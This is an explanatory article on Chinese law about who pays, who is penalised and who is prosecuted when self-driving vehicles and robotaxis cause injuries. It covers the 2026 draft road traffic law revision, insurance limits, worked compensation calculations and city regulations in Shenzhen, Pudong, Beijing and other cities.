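# How China assigns legal responsibility when autonomous systems injure people

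## Self-driving vehicles and the layers of Chinese law

When a self-driving vehicle injures someone in China, several bodies of law determine who is responsible. The Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law govern compensation for the victim. The traffic police punish driving violations under the Road Traffic Safety Law, and prosecutors bring the most serious cases under the Criminal Law. None of these statutes has a provision on automated driving, in which a system performs the whole driving task. On 25 August 2026 the national legislature held a first reading of a revision to the Road Traffic Safety Law that would add a chapter on the subject, but the revision is not yet law. For now, the rules specific to self-driving vehicles are in lower-ranking technical standards, ministry documents and city regulations.

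### Levels of automation

According to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*, China introduced a national standard in 2021 that sorts vehicles into six levels by degree of automation. The levels, numbered 0 to 5, largely follow the scale of SAE International, an engineering body, which carmakers use worldwide.

In a Level 0 car, the driver steers and controls the speed. The car may sound a warning or brake hard just before a collision, but it gives no continuous help. A Level 1 car controls either the steering or the speed. On the expressway, for example, it might keep its distance from the lorry ahead while the driver steers. A Level 2 car controls both to hold its lane and its distance, and some models also change lanes or turn at city junctions. The driver still has to watch the road throughout and correct the car's mistakes, even though the car can look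 to a passenger as if it is driving itself.

At Level 3, the commuter can stop watching the road for part of the trip. The car does all the driving on the expressway in the conditions its system was designed for. If those conditions are about to end, because of roadworks or heavy rain for instance, the car signals to the commuter, who has to take over within a short time. A Level 4 car that cannot go on brings itself to a safe stop without needing anyone to take over. Robotaxis (taxis without a driver) work at this level, usually inside a defined part of a city, and the commuter would ride in one as a passenger. A Level 5 car could make the trip on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage, but no company sells one.

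Chinese rules use the term "design operating conditions" for the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a system is meant to work. A system may work very well on a dry expressway but be unfit for use in a snowbound village.

### Who counts as the driver

The important legal boundary lies between Level 2 and Level 3. Systems up to Level 2 count as driver assistance, and those from Level 3 upwards as automated driving. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told China Youth Daily that the user of an assistance system is still driving and must keep hold of the wheel and be ready to intervene, whereas an automated system does the driving itself, and some vehicles may have no steering wheel at all (Liu, 2026, *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*). Zheng concluded that the present law's provisions on conventional vehicles cannot apply directly to automated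 ones. This is most plainly true of driving licences and penalties for drivers. It is less true of compensation, because current law places liability on the "motor-vehicle party", which means the vehicle's side of the crash, whether or not anyone was at the wheel.

Article 95 of the draft revision would put the boundary between automated driving and driver assistance into national law. It defines an automated-driving vehicle as one that, within its design operating conditions, replaces the driver and continuously and automatically performs the entire dynamic driving task. A driver-assistance function helps the driver perform part of that task within its design operating conditions. Engineers use "dynamic driving task" to mean the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and reacting to the road, but not choosing the destination.

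In Newly Possible's unofficial English translation of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, the same article also applies the rules for ordinary vehicles to cars that have only assistance functions and to automated-driving vehicles whose automated function is not active. A Level 3 car can therefore change legal category during a journey. If a commuter uses the system on the expressway and switches it off on the exit ramp, the car changes from an automated vehicle to an ordinary car with an ordinary driver.

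Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who advised the government on these provisions, told Sixth Tone that the draft leaves open who is liable during a handover between person and system. Chapter 6, which covers automated vehicles, has no article on what a person must do when the system signals a handover or how long they have to respond. Liability for a crash two seconds after the signal could therefore depend on when the function counts as having stopped.

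The boundary also responds to a problem with advertising. Critics accused carmakers of using the phrase "intelligent driving" (*zhineng jiashi*) for assistance systems in a way that suggested automation. Zheng Zhifeng linked serious crashes to users who trusted such systems too much and failed to take over in time. Article 102 of the draft would forbid product descriptions and promotion that do not match an automated function's design operating conditions. Under the definitions, the owner of a Level 2 car who uses its assistance system is still the driver, however capable the system seems.

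Most Chinese motorists who use this technology are in that position. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) cites Ministry of Industry and Information Technology figures showing that 70.5% of passenger vehicles had Level 2 functions "this year". The figure must refer to new cars, since the country had 476 million registered motor vehicles of all ages and kinds at the end of June. The first Level 3 cars had begun operating on public roads in designated areas. Authorities had opened more than 57,000 kilometres of road for testing and demonstration, and test vehicles had covered over 220 million kilometres.

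Robotaxi fleets are tiny beside those numbers but growing fast. Pony.ai's stock exchange announcement *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports that the company, one of the largest operators, had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year. The company also operates abroad and does not split the total by country. Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026) reports that Pony.ai's competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries at the end of July, and that Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October. An exact count of robotaxis on Chinese streets is therefore hard to give, but the number is probably in the thousands. Insurers' prices offer a rough outside view of the risk. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025.

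### The ranks of Chinese rules

In China, a rule's legal force depends on which body made it. The Legislation Law sets most of this hierarchy. It does not rank technical standards or ministry notices, but these matter a great deal for vehicles.

| Type of rule | Who makes it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| National law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Create crimes and set the basic rules of civil liability, which no lower rule can do |
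| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Fill in a national law, as the regulation on compulsory insurance does |
| Ministry rule | One or more ministries | Set detailed procedures for the whole country, with only minor penalties |
| Ministry notice | One or more ministries | Start trials and instruct officials, but not create penalties |
| Mandatory national standard | The central government | Set technical requirements that products must meet before sale |
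| Ordinary local regulation | The legislature of a province or larger city | Add local detail without contradicting national laws or State Council regulations |
| Special economic zone regulation | The legislature of a zone such as Shenzhen | Depart from national law inside the zone |

The central government began setting up special economic zones in 1980 to try out market reforms. The National People's Congress later allowed the zones' legislatures to vary national laws and State Council regulations, as long as they respect the Constitution and the basic principles of those laws. Under the Legislation Law, these variations apply inside the zone. Shenzhen is one of these zones, so it can adopt a rule on self-driving cars that differs from the Road Traffic Safety Law. Shanghai's legislature has held a comparable power for one district, Pudong, since 2021. Beijing has only ordinary legislative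 power, so it has to work within the Road Traffic Safety Law.

When a ministry rule conflicts with an ordinary local regulation, neither automatically prevails. The State Council gives its view first. If it favours the local regulation, that regulation applies, but if it favours the ministry rule, the Standing Committee decides. This could well matter for robotaxis, which ministries and cities both regulate.

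Many standards are only recommendations. The 2021 standard on automation levels, for example, gives engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary but imposes no duty by itself. Article 10 of the draft revision, however, would ban the production, import and sale of motor vehicles that fail to meet a mandatory standard, unless the state provides otherwise.

The draft would leave much of the detail to lower-level rules. Article 99 would require automated vehicles to carry compulsory insurance, the liability cover required for every motor vehicle, but the State Council would write the specific measures. Under Article 103, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments would draw up the procedures for testing whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules and for handling their violations. Even after the revision passes, companies and victims will have to wait for further documents to get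 some of the answers they need.

So far, almost all regulation of self-driving vehicles has come from the lower ranks of law. Sixth Tone says the result is that authorities assign responsibility for crashes inconsistently and have difficulty enforcing rules on public roads. Part of this follows from the limits shown in the table above. A city can decide where a driverless car may run and what its operator must report, but an ordinary city regulation cannot change the national rules on who compensates a victim, and no city can create a crime.

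### The draft revision so far

The legislature passed the Road Traffic Safety Law in 2003, and it took effect in 2004. Amendments in 2007, 2011 and 2021 changed individual provisions. Work on a full revision began more than a decade ago. State Council agencies asked for public comment on proposed changes in 2015 and 2021, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). The 2021 proposal added one provision on automated driving, which covered road testing and the eventual sale and use of such vehicles. The 2026 draft has 170 articles, nine of which (Articles 95 to 103) deal with automated driving.

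The Standing Committee gave this draft its first reading on 25 August 2026 and published it three days later. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the public could comment until 26 September. The committee next met from 2 to 6 November, and the proposed agenda in Legal Daily's *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行* (2026) did not include the revision. There was still no sign of a second reading in early December. NPC Observer expects the bill to pass after three readings. Since the Standing Committee usually meets every two months, the bill would pass in 2027 at the earliest, and its text may change before then.

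### Three kinds of responsibility

When a self-driving car crashes, Chinese law divides the issue of who is liable into three separate questions, and different authorities decide them.

Civil compensation is money for the victim's losses. The parties can settle it themselves or through mediation, and a court decides if they can't agree. An administrative penalty is a punishment that an official body imposes for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. For traffic violations, that body is usually the police. Article 127 of the draft revision lists the penalties as warnings, fines, confiscation, suspension or revocation of a driving licence, and administrative detention. The licence and detention penalties fit a human driver but make little sense for a company. Criminal punishment requires a conviction by a court and can include prison.

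Suppose a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat runs a red light and kills a cyclist who had the right of way. The automated function was active. One company built the car, and another, the operating company, owns it and runs the fleet. Investigators find that a maintenance supervisor at the operating company knew a camera had failed and sent the car out anyway.

The cyclist's family would have a civil claim. The compulsory insurer would pay first, up to fixed limits, and the motor-vehicle party, most likely the operating company here, would owe the rest. Current law sets this order, and Article 91 of the draft keeps it. If a defect in the car contributed to the crash, the operating company might then have a right of recourse, meaning a claim to recover its payment from the manufacturer.

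The traffic police would deal with the red light separately. Under the draft revision, they would pursue the manufacturer for it, even though another company was running the car. The supervisor could also be prosecuted as an individual, even if the insurer had paid and the manufacturer had been fined. Whether a charge succeeded would depend on the supervisor's own conduct and its connection to the death.

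The accident determination that the traffic police issue after investigating is likely to appear in all of these proceedings. It states the facts and causes of the crash and divides responsibility among the parties. It serves as evidence, but a court hearing the family's claim can depart from it.

News reports on the draft have tended to conflate these questions, especially when they say that manufacturers will be responsible for what their cars do. Those reports are based on Article 97, which deals with traffic violations and does not make the manufacturer pay the cyclist's family. Zheng Fei told Sixth Tone that the new provisions do not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability. The family's claim still starts from the general rules on motor-vehicle crashes.

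## Compensation for the injured person

A person injured in a road crash in China claims first from the vehicle's insurers and then from the people or companies responsible for the vehicle. Article 1208 of the Civil Code refers these claims to the road traffic laws and to the Code's provisions on motor-vehicle accidents. The main rule, Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, applies to self-driving cars as it does to any other motor vehicle.

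### The order of payment

Article 1213 of the Civil Code sets the order of payment. The compulsory insurer pays first, up to fixed limits. If the loss is larger, the commercial insurer pays next, on the terms of its contract. Whoever is liable for the crash pays the rest, or everything above the compulsory limits if the vehicle has no commercial cover.

The compulsory insurance limits are the same across mainland China. The policy terms of CPIC, a large Chinese insurer, list them as 180,000 yuan for death and disability, 18,000 yuan for medical costs and 2,000 yuan for property damage. If the insured side has no responsibility for the crash, the limits fall to 18,000, 1,800 and 100 yuan. *重要事项说明书* (2024), a customer notice from the insurer Sompo, lists the same figures.

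These amounts are the most the insurer will pay for one crash, so two pedestrians injured in the same robotaxi crash would have to share them. A victim also cannot use money left over in one category to cover losses in another. According to Sompo's notice, the disability category includes lost earnings, nursing, rehabilitation and the living costs of dependants. The medical category covers medicines, treatment and hospital stays.

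Hospitals must treat the injured without waiting for the claim to be settled. The compulsory insurer pays for emergency treatment up to the policy limits, and a public assistance fund can advance costs above them. The fund can then recover its money from whoever is responsible for the crash. Article 90 of the draft revision keeps this arrangement.

### Who the motor-vehicle party is

Article 76 places liability on the "motor-vehicle party" but does not say which person or company that is. Articles 1209 to 1212 of the Civil Code identify the payer in some common situations:

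- If someone rents or borrows a vehicle, the user pays. An owner or manager who was also at fault pays a corresponding share (Article 1209).
- If the owner has sold and handed over a vehicle but nobody has changed the registration, the buyer pays (Article 1210).
- If a vehicle's operator does transport business under another company's name, both are liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either (Article 1211).
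- If someone drives a vehicle without permission, that person pays, and the owner or manager answers for any fault of their own (Article 1212).

The Supreme People's Court clarified the rental rule in an interpretation that took effect on 30 June 2026. According to Huanqiu's *聚焦“开门杀”“好意同乘”等 最高法发布司法解释* (2026), the user bears full liability, and an owner or manager at fault shares it only to the extent of that fault. The victim cannot collect more than the total loss. According to a commentary from Zhejiang A&F University's legal service station, *《道路交通事故损害赔偿司法解释（二）》条文解读* (2026), an owner is usually at fault because they knew or should have known about a defect that contributed to the crash, or because they let an unfit or unlicensed person drive the vehicle.

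A robotaxi company that owns its fleet would fairly clearly have to compensate the injured person. It is the owner and the manager, and also the most natural candidate for the user, since the passenger picks the destination but has no control over the driving. Chinese courts often ask who controls a vehicle's operation and who profits from it, and the operating company does both. If the company leases its cars from an investor, it would still pay as the user. The investor would owe a share only if it was at fault, for example by handing over a car it knew had a broken sensor.

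Responsibility is harder to assign for a privately owned Level 3 car. Suppose a commuter is answering emails, as the system allows, when the car hits someone. The commuter is not driving but is still using the car to get to work, so a court could well treat the commuter as the user. In Yicai's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026), the law professor Zheng Fei said it is neither fair nor reasonable to keep the driver responsible once the system has taken control, although he was discussing traffic violations rather than compensation. National law does not yet name anyone else as responsible, though some city regulations do.

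The motor-vehicle party can also include more than one person. *乘客“开门杀”，车辆保险是否赔偿？* (2026), a newspaper report, describes a case from Shanghai's Fengxian District in which a driver stopped his car and his passenger opened a door into the path of a woman on an electric bicycle. She suffered several fractures. The police held the driver and passenger equally responsible, and the insurer argued that its commercial policy should cover only the driver's half. The court held that the two were a single motor-vehicle party in relation to the cyclist, and ordered the insurer to pay more than 320,000 yuan on top of the roughly 70,000 already advanced.

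The Supreme People's Court has since adopted the same approach nationally. An insurer cannot refuse a claim on the ground that the passenger who opened the door was not an insured person, and the compulsory insurer can recover what it paid from the passenger only if the passenger acted intentionally. This matters for robotaxis because they have no driver to check the mirror and warn the passenger. A cyclist injured by a robotaxi's door can claim on the vehicle's insurance without first working out whether the passenger or the operating company should have prevented the accident.

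### Crashes with vehicles and crashes with pedestrians

Once the compulsory insurer has paid, Article 76 divides the remaining loss in one of two ways, depending on whom the vehicle hit.

In an accident between motor vehicles, the party at fault pays, and if both were at fault, they share the loss in proportion to their fault. A driver who cannot show that the other party was at fault recovers nothing beyond the compulsory insurance.

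Pedestrians and people on non-motor vehicles, such as bicycles, have more protection. If they were not at fault, the motor-vehicle party pays. If there is evidence that they were at fault, the court reduces the motor-vehicle party's liability "appropriately", according to how serious their fault was. If the motor-vehicle party was not at fault, it pays no more than 10%. It pays nothing if the pedestrian or cyclist hit the vehicle on purpose.

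The rules overlap when neither side was at fault, for example because a sensor failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. The first rule would make the motor-vehicle party pay everything, while the 10% ceiling would excuse it from almost all of the loss. The better reading is that the ceiling applies only when the pedestrian was at fault, since the article starts by giving a blameless pedestrian full compensation. On that reading, the motor-vehicle party carries the risk of an unexplained failure.

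### A worked example

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian's losses total 1 million yuan, with 900,000 yuan in the disability category and 100,000 yuan in medical costs. The operating company owns the car and has 5 million yuan of commercial liability cover.

**(a) The pedestrian is 30% at fault.** The compulsory insurer pays its limits of 180,000 and 18,000 yuan, a total of 198,000, which leaves 802,000 yuan. If the court reduces the motor-vehicle party's liability by 30%, the party owes 70% of the balance, or 561,400 yuan. The commercial policy can cover this amount, so the operating company should pay nothing directly. The pedestrian receives 759,400 yuan.

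This is 59,400 yuan more than 70% of the total loss, because the reduction for fault applies only to the balance. The calculation assumes that 30% fault leads to exactly a 30% reduction, which Article 76 does not require. Some provincial regulations set their own percentages. With a 20% reduction, the pedestrian would receive 839,600 yuan.

**(b) The vehicle side is not at fault.** The pedestrian alone caused the crash, perhaps by running out from behind a barrier. The compulsory insurer pays the lower limits of 18,000 and 1,800 yuan, a total of 19,800. The motor-vehicle party owes at most 10% of the remaining 980,200 yuan, or 98,020 yuan. The pedestrian receives no more than 117,820 yuan.

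The last row of the table shows the result if neither side was at fault, under the reading of Article 76 given above. It assumes that the insurer applies its lower limits, but the pedestrian's total would be the same with the higher limits.

| Who was at fault | Compulsory insurer pays | Commercial insurer or operating company pays | Pedestrian receives | Pedestrian bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 30%, vehicle side 70% | 198,000 | 561,400 | 759,400 | 240,600 |
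| Pedestrian only | 19,800 | Up to 98,020 | Up to 117,820 | At least 882,180 |
| Neither | 19,800 | 980,200 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If the victim had been driving another car, the first row would be the same. In the other two rows, the victim would receive only 19,800 yuan, because when a vehicle is not at fault in a collision with another vehicle, only its compulsory insurance pays.

### What fault means when software drives

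A court must decide whether the robotaxi drove badly in any crash between vehicles and when a pedestrian was partly at fault, but not when the pedestrian was blameless.

The question is easier for driver assistance, because the human is still driving. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published guiding cases on road safety crimes, holding that drivers remain fully responsible after they switch on such a system (Xinhua, *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech*, 2026). Those are criminal cases, but a civil court would probably also treat the human as the driver.

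With automated driving, a court can still look for a careless person. The operating company may have skipped maintenance, delayed a software update or sent the car out in fog that its system could not handle. A remote operator may have ignored an alert. This approach fits the existing law well, since the Supreme People's Court already defines an owner's fault in terms of looking after the vehicle. But software can make a bad decision even if everyone has done their job. The motor-vehicle party would then be "faultless", and a driver whose car the robotaxi hit would get only 19,800 yuan for injuries.

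Another answer is to judge the driving itself. If the car ran a red light or failed to brake when a careful driver would have, the motor-vehicle party would be at fault, whatever the software's reason for the error. Traffic police already compare a vehicle's movements with the traffic rules when they prepare an accident determination, and a victim would not have to investigate the code. The objection is that fault normally means a person could and should have acted differently. Because software is not a person, "fault" would here mean only substandard driving.

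Those who favour judging the driving still have to choose a standard. A court could compare the automated car with a careful human driver or, because its sensors may detect a pedestrian in the dark long before a human could, with other automated cars. Suppose that in case (b) a human could not have avoided the pedestrian but a good automated system would have slowed down in time, and the court puts 20% of the fault on the vehicle side. The higher insurance limits then apply, the motor-vehicle party owes 20% of the 802,000 yuan balance, and the pedestrian receives 358,400 yuan instead of 117,820. The stricter standard helps victims, but it could also make the motor-vehicle party liable where a human driver would owe very little.

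Some scholars would prefer not to base liability on driver fault at all. Zheng Zhifeng told China Youth Daily that rules built on the driver, manual driving and driving errors need to change, because it makes little sense to look for a driver's responsibility when the system was driving. One alternative is strict liability, under which the owner or operating company would pay without proof of fault. Another is to rely more on product defect claims against the manufacturer.

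Judging the driving against that of a careful human is the most practical of these approaches for the injured person under current law. It requires no new statute, and the victim does not have to prove how the software failed. The operating company can raise that issue later in a recourse claim against the manufacturer.

### Passengers

A robotaxi passenger has an additional claim under their contract with the company that provides the ride. Article 823 of the Civil Code makes a carrier liable for a passenger's death or injury during the journey. The carrier avoids liability only if the passenger's own health caused the harm, or if the carrier proves that the passenger caused it deliberately or through gross negligence.

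The passenger does not need to show that the robotaxi drove badly. If a lorry hits a robotaxi waiting correctly at a red light, the passenger can still bring a contract claim against the carrier, which can then pursue the lorry's side. The passenger may instead bring an ordinary injury claim, which might be preferable if the lorry's insurer is likely to pay quickly. Ordinary carelessness by the passenger, such as not wearing a seat belt, does not defeat the contract claim, but a court may reduce the damages.

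Article 823 also protects people whom the carrier allows to travel without a ticket, so a company that offers free rides during a trial may still owe its passengers compensation. But when someone is injured during a free lift in a private car, Article 1217 reduces the liability of the motor-vehicle party unless the vehicle's user acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Under the new court interpretation, a police finding that the user was fully responsible for the crash does not by itself prove gross negligence.

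CPIC's terms exclude people inside a vehicle from its compulsory insurance, so a passenger injured when a robotaxi hits a wall gets nothing from that policy. Compensation has to come from insurance the carrier has bought for passengers, or from the carrier.

The person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car may be worse off. Zhou Yanfang, who heads strategic research at CPIC's parent group, told National Business Daily (*道交法修订草案迎审议*, 2026) that this person is now the car's user rather than its controller, and can become a victim of the system's errors. The industry has no clear rules on covering such injuries. Zhou suggested studying whether compulsory insurance or product liability insurance should cover them.

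### What the draft revision would change

The draft revision would change very little for the injured person. Article 91 repeats the scheme in Article 76, including the 10% ceiling, with minor wording changes, so the calculations above would give the same results.

Several news reports give a different impression. A subheading in National Business Daily's account of the draft assigns responsibility to carmakers when automated driving is active. Li's *自动驾驶人机权责首次划定* (2026), a Beijing Business Today article, cites industry insiders who expect responsibility for crashes to move from the driver to the system, starting at Level 3.

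No article in Chapter 6 requires the manufacturer to compensate the victim of a crash. The closest is Article 101, which applies after regulators find a safety risk in an automated-driving system. It mentions compensation for losses alongside recalls, repairs and refunds, but leaves the details to other laws. Victims can already sue a manufacturer over a defective car, and Article 93, which is outside the chapter, preserves that liability.

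The Ministry of Public Security's earlier proposal, *道路交通安全法（修订建议稿）* (2021), would have had the authorities determine the responsibility of both the driver and the developer of the automated-driving system after a violation or crash. It left compensation to other laws. The 2026 draft has no wording that connects the developer with crashes.

Zhang Li, deputy dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the omission is sensible for now. He told Yicai that to regulate civil liability, the road law would have to add new liable parties, such as manufacturers, service operators and system developers, and that it may be too early to do so. Waiting avoids setting a rule before courts have seen many cases. One drawback is that people buying Level 3 cars will not know whether they will be liable for the car's driving.

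### Insurance for automated vehicles

Article 99 of the draft leaves the specific measures on compulsory insurance to the State Council. It also encourages, but does not require, manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy commercial insurance.

The article does not say who must buy the compulsory policy. Article 22, in Newly Possible's translation, places that duty on the owners and managers of motor vehicles in general and ties their premiums to the vehicle's violations and crashes. An owner's premium could therefore rise because of a violation for which Article 97 would hold the manufacturer responsible. The State Council's measures will need to address this. They could also revise the definition of the insured, which in CPIC's terms means the policyholder and any lawful driver with permission to use the vehicle. An operating company qualifies as the policyholder, but the definition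 does not obviously cover a remote operator.

Test fleets already need much more than the compulsory minimum. Rules that three ministries issued in 2021 require at least 5 million yuan of accident liability cover for each vehicle, or a compensation guarantee of the same amount, in addition to compulsory insurance. These rules cover road testing and demonstration, although news reports often give the 5 million yuan figure as the requirement for robotaxis generally. The conditions for a paid service depend largely on the city.

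Private owners have had fewer options. Long Ge, co-founder of Zhongtuobang, said in Beijing Business Today's *智能网联新能源车险示范条款“过审”* (2026) that older commercial terms recognise only human drivers. Insurers often refuse to pay for damaged lidar, a laser sensor, because they treat it as a modification. They set prices without considering the software version or the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Carmakers keep the crash data, so an insurer that has paid a victim finds it hard to recover money from them.

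In November 2026 the Insurance Association of China approved model terms for connected and automated electric vehicles in trial areas. The terms are not compulsory, but since 1 November property insurers have in principle had to use model terms wherever they exist, and an insurer that does not must explain why in its actuarial report. Long expects carmakers to share some data and accept a system in which insurers pay first and recover the money later. Victims would then not have to wait while the companies argued about the cause.

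A product for private buyers followed within weeks. On 8 December 凤凰网's *国内首个智驾险在北京试点上线 首批覆盖八家车企372款车型* (2026), citing the magazine *Caijing*, reported that a commercial policy for Level 2 to Level 4 electric vehicles had gone on sale in a Beijing trial. It initially covers 372 Level 2 models from eight carmakers, plus Level 3 cars from BAIC and a Level 4 fleet in the city's demonstration zone. The main policy covers crashes during assisted driving on expressways and city streets, automatic parking, charging and software updates. It also protects people operating the vehicle from outside and people getting in or out. Buyers can pay extra to double the cover limit while the automated function is active. For now the trial mainly covers new electric vehicles, and petrol cars with driver assistance do not qualify.

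According to Li, Cui Dongshu of the China Automobile Dealers Association expects owners to insure the car for when the system is off and carmakers to buy product liability insurance for when it is on. Zheng Fei also expects a combination of ordinary car insurance and manufacturers' cover. But the draft leaves the motor-vehicle party liable whether the system is on or off. Under a strict division, an owner who bought insurance only for manual driving could have to pay for a crash that happened while the system was in control.

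Insurers also have little evidence for setting prices. Zhou told National Business Daily that there have been few crashes involving cars at Level 3 and above, and that disputes over responsibility have kept data from reaching insurers. The data they do get can become outdated quickly, because a car's past accident record may not predict how it will drive after a software update. Dai Haiyan, who runs the China business of the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions, said that the technology changes fast and that systems differ by brand, model and software version.

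## City rules on who is responsible when nobody drives

National law makes the motor-vehicle party pay for a crash, but it does not specify who that party is when a system is driving. Cities began to address this in 2022. Shenzhen and Shanghai's Pudong district each named a payer, while Beijing drafted a similar rule and then dropped it. None of the three requires the manufacturer to pay the victim first.

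### Shenzhen

Shenzhen acted first, with Shenzhen People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2022), in force since 1 August 2022. 中国日报网's *深圳8月1日起将允许无人驾驶汽车上路* (2022) described it as China's first regulation written for such vehicles, and expected its liability rules to help fill a legal gap. Three articles do most of the work:

- **Violations (Article 51).** If the vehicle has a driver, the police punish the driver. If a fully automated vehicle has none, they punish the owner and manager, but without licence points.
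- **Compensation (Article 53).** Once the vehicle's side is responsible for a crash, the driver pays. If a fully automated vehicle has no driver, the owner and manager pay.
- **Recourse (Article 54).** If a defect in the vehicle caused the damage, whoever paid the victim can claim from the manufacturer or seller.

Article 53 has no exception for when the system is in control, so a commuter in a Level 3 car pays for the system's mistakes. Article 35 helps explain why, because it shows that the city's legislature still expected a person to supervise the car. It requires the driver of a Level 3 or Level 4 car to stay in the driver's seat, watch the vehicle and its surroundings, and be ready to take over at any time. A commuter who answers emails on a Shenzhen expressway is therefore breaking the city's rules, although the usual definition of Level 3 allows it.

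The rule for vehicles without a driver applies only to "fully automatic" vehicles, which Article 3 defines as able to do whatever a human driver could do on all kinds of roads. These are Level 5 cars, which no company sells. Article 34 requires a Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, to have a driver.

A second obstacle is registration, because Article 50 limits the liability chapter to lawfully registered vehicles. Article 19 leaves crashes during road tests and demonstrations to separate rules. If an empty robotaxi on a temporary test plate injures a cyclist in Shenzhen, the clause on owners and managers, as worded, does not apply. The operating company would probably still have to pay as the vehicle's user under the Civil Code.

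The phrase "owner and manager" is also ambiguous. The official English translation joins the two with "and", but the Chinese text separates them with a listing comma, which could mean either or both. This makes no difference if one company owns and runs the fleet. If an investor owns the cars and leases them out, whether the investor has to pay could depend on which reading applies.

### Shanghai's Pudong district

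Shanghai's definition suits robotaxis better. Shanghai People's Congress' *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022) apply to vehicles with neither a driver nor a safety operator on board, whatever their level of automation. They cover everything from road tests to full commercial service on roads the city designates.

Under Article 28, the police take up traffic violations with the vehicle's owner or manager. Under Article 29, the police first determine responsibility for a crash using the ordinary traffic laws. If the vehicle's side is liable, the enterprise the vehicle belongs to compensates the victim. That enterprise can then recover the money from whoever was responsible for the failure, such as the developer of the driving system, the vehicle manufacturer or an equipment supplier. The usual insurance rules still apply, so insurers pay before the enterprise does.

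Pudong lists more parties from whom the enterprise can seek recourse than Shenzhen, which lists only the manufacturer and seller. This reflects how companies divide the work of building robotaxis, since one may make the car, another the driving software and a third the sensors. However, the enterprise can recover only "in accordance with law", so it needs a legal ground, such as a contract or the rules on defective products.

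The Provisions do not specify whether a leased vehicle counts as belonging to the finance company that owns it or the operating company that runs it. The operating company is the better reading, because the duties elsewhere in the text fall on the enterprise that applies to run the vehicles. Applicants must have independent legal personality, so private owners cannot apply.

### Beijing

Beijing's legislature considered specifying who must compensate victims but decided against it. The city's consultation draft of June 2024, *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）*, had two liability clauses. Under Article 27, the police would have penalised the driver if there was one in the vehicle, and otherwise the owner or manager. Under Article 29, existing rules would have applied to a crash if the automated function was off. If it was on and the vehicle's side was responsible, the owner or manager would have compensated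 the victim and could then have claimed from a responsible manufacturer or seller.

Unlike Shenzhen's rules, the draft would have made the owner of a Level 3 car pay for injuries that happened while the system was driving, even if someone else was in the driver's seat.

The final text, Beijing People's Congress' *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024), contains neither rule. Under Article 31, the traffic police investigate and handle violations and crashes according to the relevant national provisions. The regulation, in force since 1 April 2025, does not specify who compensates the victim. MLex's *Chinese capital expands autonomous vehicle use, defers liability decision* (2025) described the city as stepping back from local efforts to determine accident liability.

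The final text also opened the scheme to private cars. The draft had listed taxis, buses, car rental, freight and city services such as street cleaning. Article 23 now lists personal travel first, and Article 30 allows it for cars that are in the official product catalogue and meet national conditions. The draft's compensation clause would have made private owners pay for the errors of their cars' driving systems, which may be one reason the legislature dropped the clause.

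According to some press reports, Beijing places "main responsibility" on the manufacturer. The phrase probably comes from Article 35, which gives manufacturers *zhuti zeren* for product quality and production consistency (meaning that cars leaving the factory match the approved model). *Zhuti zeren*, often translated as "main" or "primary" responsibility, is a stock phrase in Chinese regulation for an organisation's duty to keep its own activities in order. The article also covers testing, software updates and warnings to users, but it does not address crashes or compensation.

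Article 36 uses the same phrase for a different group of companies, giving those that run road pilots, including robotaxi services, *zhuti zeren* for work safety. The phrase does not decide who pays a crash victim, because if it did, Beijing would have two main payers. A victim who wants to sue the manufacturer must rely on national product liability law, as in a city with no such regulation.

### Hangzhou, Shantou and the spread of local rules

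Other cities have been more willing to specify who is responsible for a traffic violation than who pays for an injury. Hangzhou People's Congress' *杭州市智能网联车辆测试与应用促进条例* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, allows the police to penalise the driver or safety operator, or the vehicle's owner or manager if it has neither. For crashes, Article 28 requires the authorities to consider how each party's conduct contributed and how serious its fault was, which is the ordinary national test, but it doesn't specify who pays.

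Hangzhou defines a safety operator as someone who monitors the vehicle and can take control of it through the cloud, which makes that person a remote operator in the sense used here. Under this wording, the police could fine an employee at a desk when a robotaxi runs a red light. In Pudong, they would pursue the vehicle's owner or manager, normally a company.

Shantou is a special economic zone like Shenzhen, but its consultation draft, *汕头经济特区智能网联车辆测试与应用促进条例（征求意见稿）*, is closer to Hangzhou's approach. The driver would be responsible for violations, or the owner and manager if there was no driver, and national traffic law would govern crashes. A separate rule covers low-speed delivery and street-cleaning vehicles. If one of these injured a pedestrian or cyclist, the police would handle the crash by reference to the liability rules for motor vehicles. For violations, they would penalise the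 person responsible, or the operating entity if they could not identify anyone.

More cities have since issued or drafted rules. Amara reported in *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development* that Wuhan's regulation would take effect on 1 March 2025, with measures on industrial development, technology and infrastructure. Guangzhou's legislature drafted rules to expand automated taxis and buses and to support automated vehicles at airports, ports and highways, according to China Daily's *Guangzhou drafts rules for self-driving* (2024). Changsha followed with its own regulation in 2026. Asked how it would help local industry, Tao Lu, a deputy director of the city's industry bureau, cited Changsha's early start and its five national-level licences (长沙晚报网, *关于《长沙市自动驾驶汽车发展条例》相关问题的解读*, 2026).

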